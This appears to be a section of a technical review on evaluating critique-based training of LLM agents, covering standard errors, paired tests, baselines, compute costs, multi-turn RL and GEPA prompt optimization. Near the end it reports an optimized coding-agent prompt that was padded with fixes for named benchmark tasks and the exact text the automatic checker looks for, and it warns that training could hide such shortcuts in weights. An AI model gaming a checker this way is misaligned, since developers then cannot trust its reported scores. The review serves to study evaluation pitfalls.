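A method that met both conditions would use a critic that judges each action from the history alone and is never trained on results. The agent would imitate the revised actions without filtering them by outcome. This is close to Natural Language Actor-Critic with an untrained critic. Such a critic could make the agent worse, as GPT-4.1 did in the CAST experiments.

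Zhang and MONA also conflict over how to make such a critic accurate. Zhang argues that a critic's scores are only a proxy for credit unless a developer calibrates them against what happens when the agent takes different actions, but MONA rules out rewards that depend on those results. A workable compromise may be to audit the critic against outcomes occasionally and have a person decide what to change. Outcomes would still influence training, but through a few human decisions instead of every weight update.

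## Judging whether critiques caused an improvement

An agent trained on critiques can beat its baseline for reasons unrelated to the critiques. The test may have been too small, the baseline may have been badly tuned, or the critique method may have used more compute. A developer can check for each of these problems, but most published comparisons leave at least one unchecked.

### How large a gain chance can produce

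Modecrua and colleagues report that training raised their 4B agent's success rate on τ²-bench airline tasks from 63.8% to 66.7%, a gain of 2.9 points. The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks four times. If all 200 attempts were independent, the standard error of the 66.7% figure would be 3.3 points. If the four attempts at a task always had the same result, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be 6.7 points.

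The truth lies in between. With n tasks, k attempts at each and an average success rate p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nk}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{pass}^2-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. Saeidi and colleagues report a pass^1 of 32.5% and a pass^2 of 28.3% for an untrained Qwen3-4B on 50 airline tasks. That gives a ρ of about 0.81 and, with four attempts per task, a standard error of 6.1 points. Attempts at the same task agreed so often that the repeats added little.

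A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores, so its standard error is larger than either score's. If the two tests are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the 2.9-point gain is between 4.8 and 9.5 points. Even at 4.8 points, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 12. Detecting a gain of this size 80% of the time would take about 4,200 independent attempts per agent.

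Modecrua and colleagues report scores between 59.1% and 66.7% for this version of the agent in one table, but 69.3% after 180 training steps in another. If both tables describe the same checkpoint, its score changed on retesting by almost as much as the claimed gain.

These are the standard errors for other test sizes, in percentage points, with four attempts per task. They apply to a success rate of either two thirds or one third:

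| Tasks | One task is worth | Attempts independent | Attempts always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 114 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

CAST's telecom test has 18 tasks and its telehealth test has 20. On telehealth, the 4B CAST agent's pass^4 was 30%, compared with 20% for rejection fine-tuning, a difference of two tasks (six against four).

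### Comparing agents task by task

Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both agents alike. A paired comparison removes the shared part by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and averaging the differences.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared a rewritten prompt with the original on the same 250 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B solved 204 problems with both prompts, 22 only with the new one, 3 only with the old one, and 21 with neither. The gain in accuracy is (22 − 3)/250, or 7.6 percentage points. Its standard error is 3.0 points if the results are treated as two separate samples and 1.9 if they are paired by problem.

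The researchers then used a permutation test. If the new prompt made no difference, each of the 25 problems where the two prompts gave different results would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 3 would then happen about twice in 10,000 tries.

If each agent attempts a task several times, the developer should average each agent's results on that task before subtracting. Repeated attempts are still useful because pairing doesn't remove the simulated customer's randomness. Pairing also requires results for each task, which Modecrua and colleagues have promised for a later version of their paper.

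### Repeating the training

A large test measures one trained agent accurately, but training again with a different random seed produces a different agent, so the method's average gain may be much smaller than the first agent's. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) optimized a prompt for Qwen3.6-27B with three seeds. Validation scores varied little, at 92.3% ± 2.2, but success on held-out episodes was 77.1% ± 14.2. With 64 episodes per prompt, sampling error explains only about five points of that spread. Hong and colleagues averaged three training runs and Adhinarta and colleagues averaged four, but many of the gains in this field come from a single run.

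Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint adds another error. If a developer tests five equally good checkpoints, each with an independent standard error of 3.3 points, the highest-scoring one will look 3.9 points better than it is, on average.

Giummarra and colleagues found this effect with SkillOpt, a method that edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 20 attempted edits raised the score on 50 selection problems by 6 points, but the score on the test problems rose by only 0.4 points. In their simulation, picking the best of 20 useless edits typically produced an apparent gain of 6.2 points. The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

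### Counting the whole cost

Gradient steps are a poor measure of compute because they leave out the text that a critique method generates. CAST's critics flag about a third of the agent's actions, so a run with 20 actions needs 20 critiques, about seven revisions and about seven critiques of those revisions. That makes roughly 54 model calls instead of 20, and more if the critic rejects some of the revisions.

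Producing the labels takes compute that rejection fine-tuning doesn't need. Six prompted models examine every action in 2,500 runs, which comes to 300,000 calls at 20 actions per run. Saeidi and colleagues tried labellers with 27B and 122B parameters and found that the larger one produced better labels. The agents they trained have 4B or 8B parameters. A fair comparison would let rejection fine-tuning use the same total compute by giving it more runs.

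Rewriting a prompt can add computation each time someone uses the agent. The rewritten maths prompt in Giummarra and colleagues' test raised the input from about 163 to 1,414 tokens per question. Qwen's answers became shorter, but the total still rose by 63%, from 1,382 to 2,253 tokens. Changing the weights adds no such recurring computation unless the critic stays in use.

### Which part of the method helped

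A critique method usually gives the agent extra attempts, another model's knowledge and a different update procedure along with the critiques. Separating these takes additional training runs, each of which leaves out one ingredient:

| Comparison | What a remaining lead would show | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the same teacher, without critiques | Critiques add something to the teacher's solutions | Hao and colleagues: solutions with and without reflections |
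| Turn the same critic's judgments into step scores | The wording matters | Hong and colleagues: text used only to rank actions |
| Replace each critique with "this is wrong" | The content matters, beyond the extra attempt | Song and colleagues; Critique-GRPO |
| Swap critiques between runs | The critique has to fit the run | Adhinarta and colleagues: solutions to other problems |

None of these tests shows in general whether critiques cause improvement. Reflections helped only one of Hao and colleagues' two models, and a fixed sentence produced about two fifths of Critique-GRPO's gain. Adhinarta and colleagues swapped solutions instead of critiques, so they didn't directly test whether a critique has to match the run it comments on.

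CAST's main control is rejection fine-tuning, which tests whether the critiques add anything beyond training on successful runs alone. It doesn't control for the 122B labeller's knowledge. That would require having the labeller attempt the tasks and training the small agent to imitate its successful runs.

A developer can test which part of a critique helps by replacing it with one of two others. The first is a critique of another failed run of the same task. In the exchange task, this critique may still mention the limit of one modification per order. If it works as well as the right critique, the agent needed the rule but not the location of its mistake. The second is a critique from an unrelated task, which removes the rule too but keeps the length and style. An empty critique removes all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

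### Changing the test conditions

An agent that will work without its critic should be tested without it. Yang and colleagues didn't report a test result without the critic for Critique-Guided Improvement.

Which agent looks better can also depend on the value of k reported. On retail tasks, CAST's 4B agent scored lower than the agent trained with rejection fine-tuning on pass^1 but higher on pass^2 (19.6% to 18.3%), and its lead grew to 3.1 points on pass^3 and 4.3 on pass^4. The pass^4 lead is slightly less than one standard error for an unpaired comparison.

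A test in a new domain needs the untrained model's score for comparison, as CAST's losses on airline tasks show. Modecrua and colleagues report that their 4B agent scored 77.4% on retail tasks and 32.0% on telecom tasks, but they don't give the untrained model's score on either. They describe the retail result in the text as transfer from airline training, but label retail as "trained" in the table.

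Even within one domain, training and test tasks can be too similar. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) groups questions by the article they came from and puts each group entirely in training, validation or test. Its 500 test questions cover 254 topics that the optimizer never saw. For a shop, the equivalent would be to keep all variants of one request in the same split.

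### What multi-turn reinforcement learning improves

The turn limit can decide which agent wins. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task: tool calls, programming, database queries and a grid game called FrozenLake. They then varied the number of turns allowed. For Qwen3-8B on BFCL, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts was:

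| Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with varied turn limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| 12 | 23.2% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| 18 | 29.4% | 39.0% | 43.2% |
| 24 | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary GRPO helped when the agent had plenty of turns, but had no effect or did slight harm when it had few. Although some tasks can't be solved in six turns, both agents scored well below the best possible score.

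To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. They scored programs by the share of unit tests passed and calculated the exact value of each FrozenLake move. The GRPO-trained 4B model chose better actions than the untrained model in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. After the researchers deliberately introduced an error, those shares were 67.3% and 65.7%. On BFCL, the trained model corrected a failed tool call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

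Outcome training had therefore taught the model to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them. An agent can rewrite a faulty program, but in the customer service exchange task it can modify the order only once and can't undo the change. A critique method that prevents mistakes might look no better than GRPO on programming but still be much better on customer service. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments trained on written critiques.

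Exact move values made the FrozenLake agent more reliable under tight limits. But step scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, which rated each action from 0 to 10 before execution, didn't consistently help, particularly on BFCL.

The last column of the table comes from BudgetMix, which keeps the outcome reward and draws a different turn limit for each group of runs. Averaged over both models, four tasks and three training algorithms, it beat training with a fixed limit by 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the usual turns, and did about as well when they had the full number. It needs no critic, so any critique method said to make agents more careful should be compared with it.

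### Supervised baselines

A weak baseline can reverse a result, as Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, show. Their study trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, on three public datasets of tool calls and a mixture of them. Each model learned by supervised fine-tuning, by GRPO, or by fine-tuning on half of the data followed by GRPO on the rest. The supervised runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For the 4B model, the study also fine-tuned all the weights. These are the shares of test examples with every call correct, when the training and test data came from the same dataset:

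| Training, Qwen3-4B | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 28.1% | 45.3% |
| Supervised, all weights | 80.4% | 22.8% | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 83.3% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Supervised, LoRA | 88.0% | 30.4% | 47.6% |

GRPO beats one of the two supervised baselines on all three datasets but loses to the other on all three. LoRA was best in 15 of the 18 combinations of model size and dataset.

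On other datasets, Laskar and colleagues report that GRPO was best in 29 of 54 comparisons, with an average lead over supervised training of less than one point. But 18 of the 54 involve models trained on the mixture, which includes examples from all three datasets. In the other 36, where the test dataset was new to the model, GRPO was best in 25 and led supervised training by 1.4 points on average. Three comparisons pull that average down. In each, a model trained with GRPO on ToolACE scored 18 to 34 points below its supervised counterpart on xLAM. More than half of ToolACE's examples require no tool call, while every xLAM example requires one, so these models may have learned to avoid calling tools.

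This evidence covers single responses, not whole conversations. The reward also gave partial credit for the format, the tool's name and its arguments, so it was denser than a pass-or-fail score. GRPO used much more compute per example, and the study didn't match the methods on compute. The study still gives a good reason to include both a LoRA baseline and a well-tuned run on the outcome reward in any comparison. A difference in learning rate alone may explain most of the gap between sparse and dense rewards that Modecrua and colleagues found.

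### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

If a critique contains a useful rule, a developer can add the rule to the agent's prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this:

1. The agent attempts a few tasks with the current prompt.
2. A language model reads the runs, their scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, the program tests it on a larger validation set.
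4. The program keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and picks one of these to rewrite next.

Keeping several prompts stops the search from getting stuck on one early success. With Qwen3-8B, the test scores were:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
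| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The paper's "up to 35x fewer" figure is based only on the 678 runs GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt. In total, GEPA used about one-sixth as many runs as GRPO on average.

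More than 90% of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs, which suggests it was a weak baseline there. The main GRPO experiments used LoRA, though Agrawal, Tan and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all the weights. GEPA also received written feedback while GRPO received only scores, so the two differed in the information they received as well as in how they learned.

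Later papers are more favorable to weight updates. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's first author, write that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing weights. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and found that alternating GEPA with reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. Based on their fitted curves, the combination would level off at 47.4% on predicting program outputs, compared with 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone, and at 25.0% on hard fact-checking questions, compared with 17.3%. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) had similarly found that combining GRPO with an older prompt optimizer, MIPROv2, gave results 5% better than MIPROv2 alone and 3% better than GRPO alone.

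GEPA's gains also vary between models and tasks. In Giummarra and colleagues' October 2026 tests, it raised maths scores by 5.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 7.6 for Qwen3.8-27B, but didn't improve HotpotQA scores for either. Their HotpotQA test put all the paragraphs in the prompt, whereas the original agent had to search for them, so this isn't an exact replication. It also didn't include a GRPO run. *ROMA* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini averaged 30.0% on AIME 2025 with GEPA, while the original GEPA paper reports 59.3% for the same model. The setups may differ, but the gap is much larger than most gains in this field.

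*GEPA-Curator* (2026) found that ordinary GEPA improved agents' success on website tasks by a little over 6% compared with the starting prompt. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to rewrite the prompt of the critic, a model that reviews tool calls. Accuracy on BFCL rose from 91.0% to 92.5% when a call was needed and from 87.6% to 90.4% when none was. The critic's prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

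A rewritten prompt can overfit, but a person can read it and spot the problem. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a coding agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195, adding fixes for named benchmark tasks, with exact file paths and text that the automatic checker looks for. Training could put the same shortcuts into a model's weights without anyone noticing.

GEPA's six tasks didn't include customer service, where it would be easy to compare rewriting the prompt with training the weights. The same critic would comment on the same failed runs, and the developer would use its comments for each method separately. In the exchange task, the lesson is just "Ask for every item before modifying an order." If adding that line to the prompt fixes most of the failures, there is little left for training on critiques to improve.
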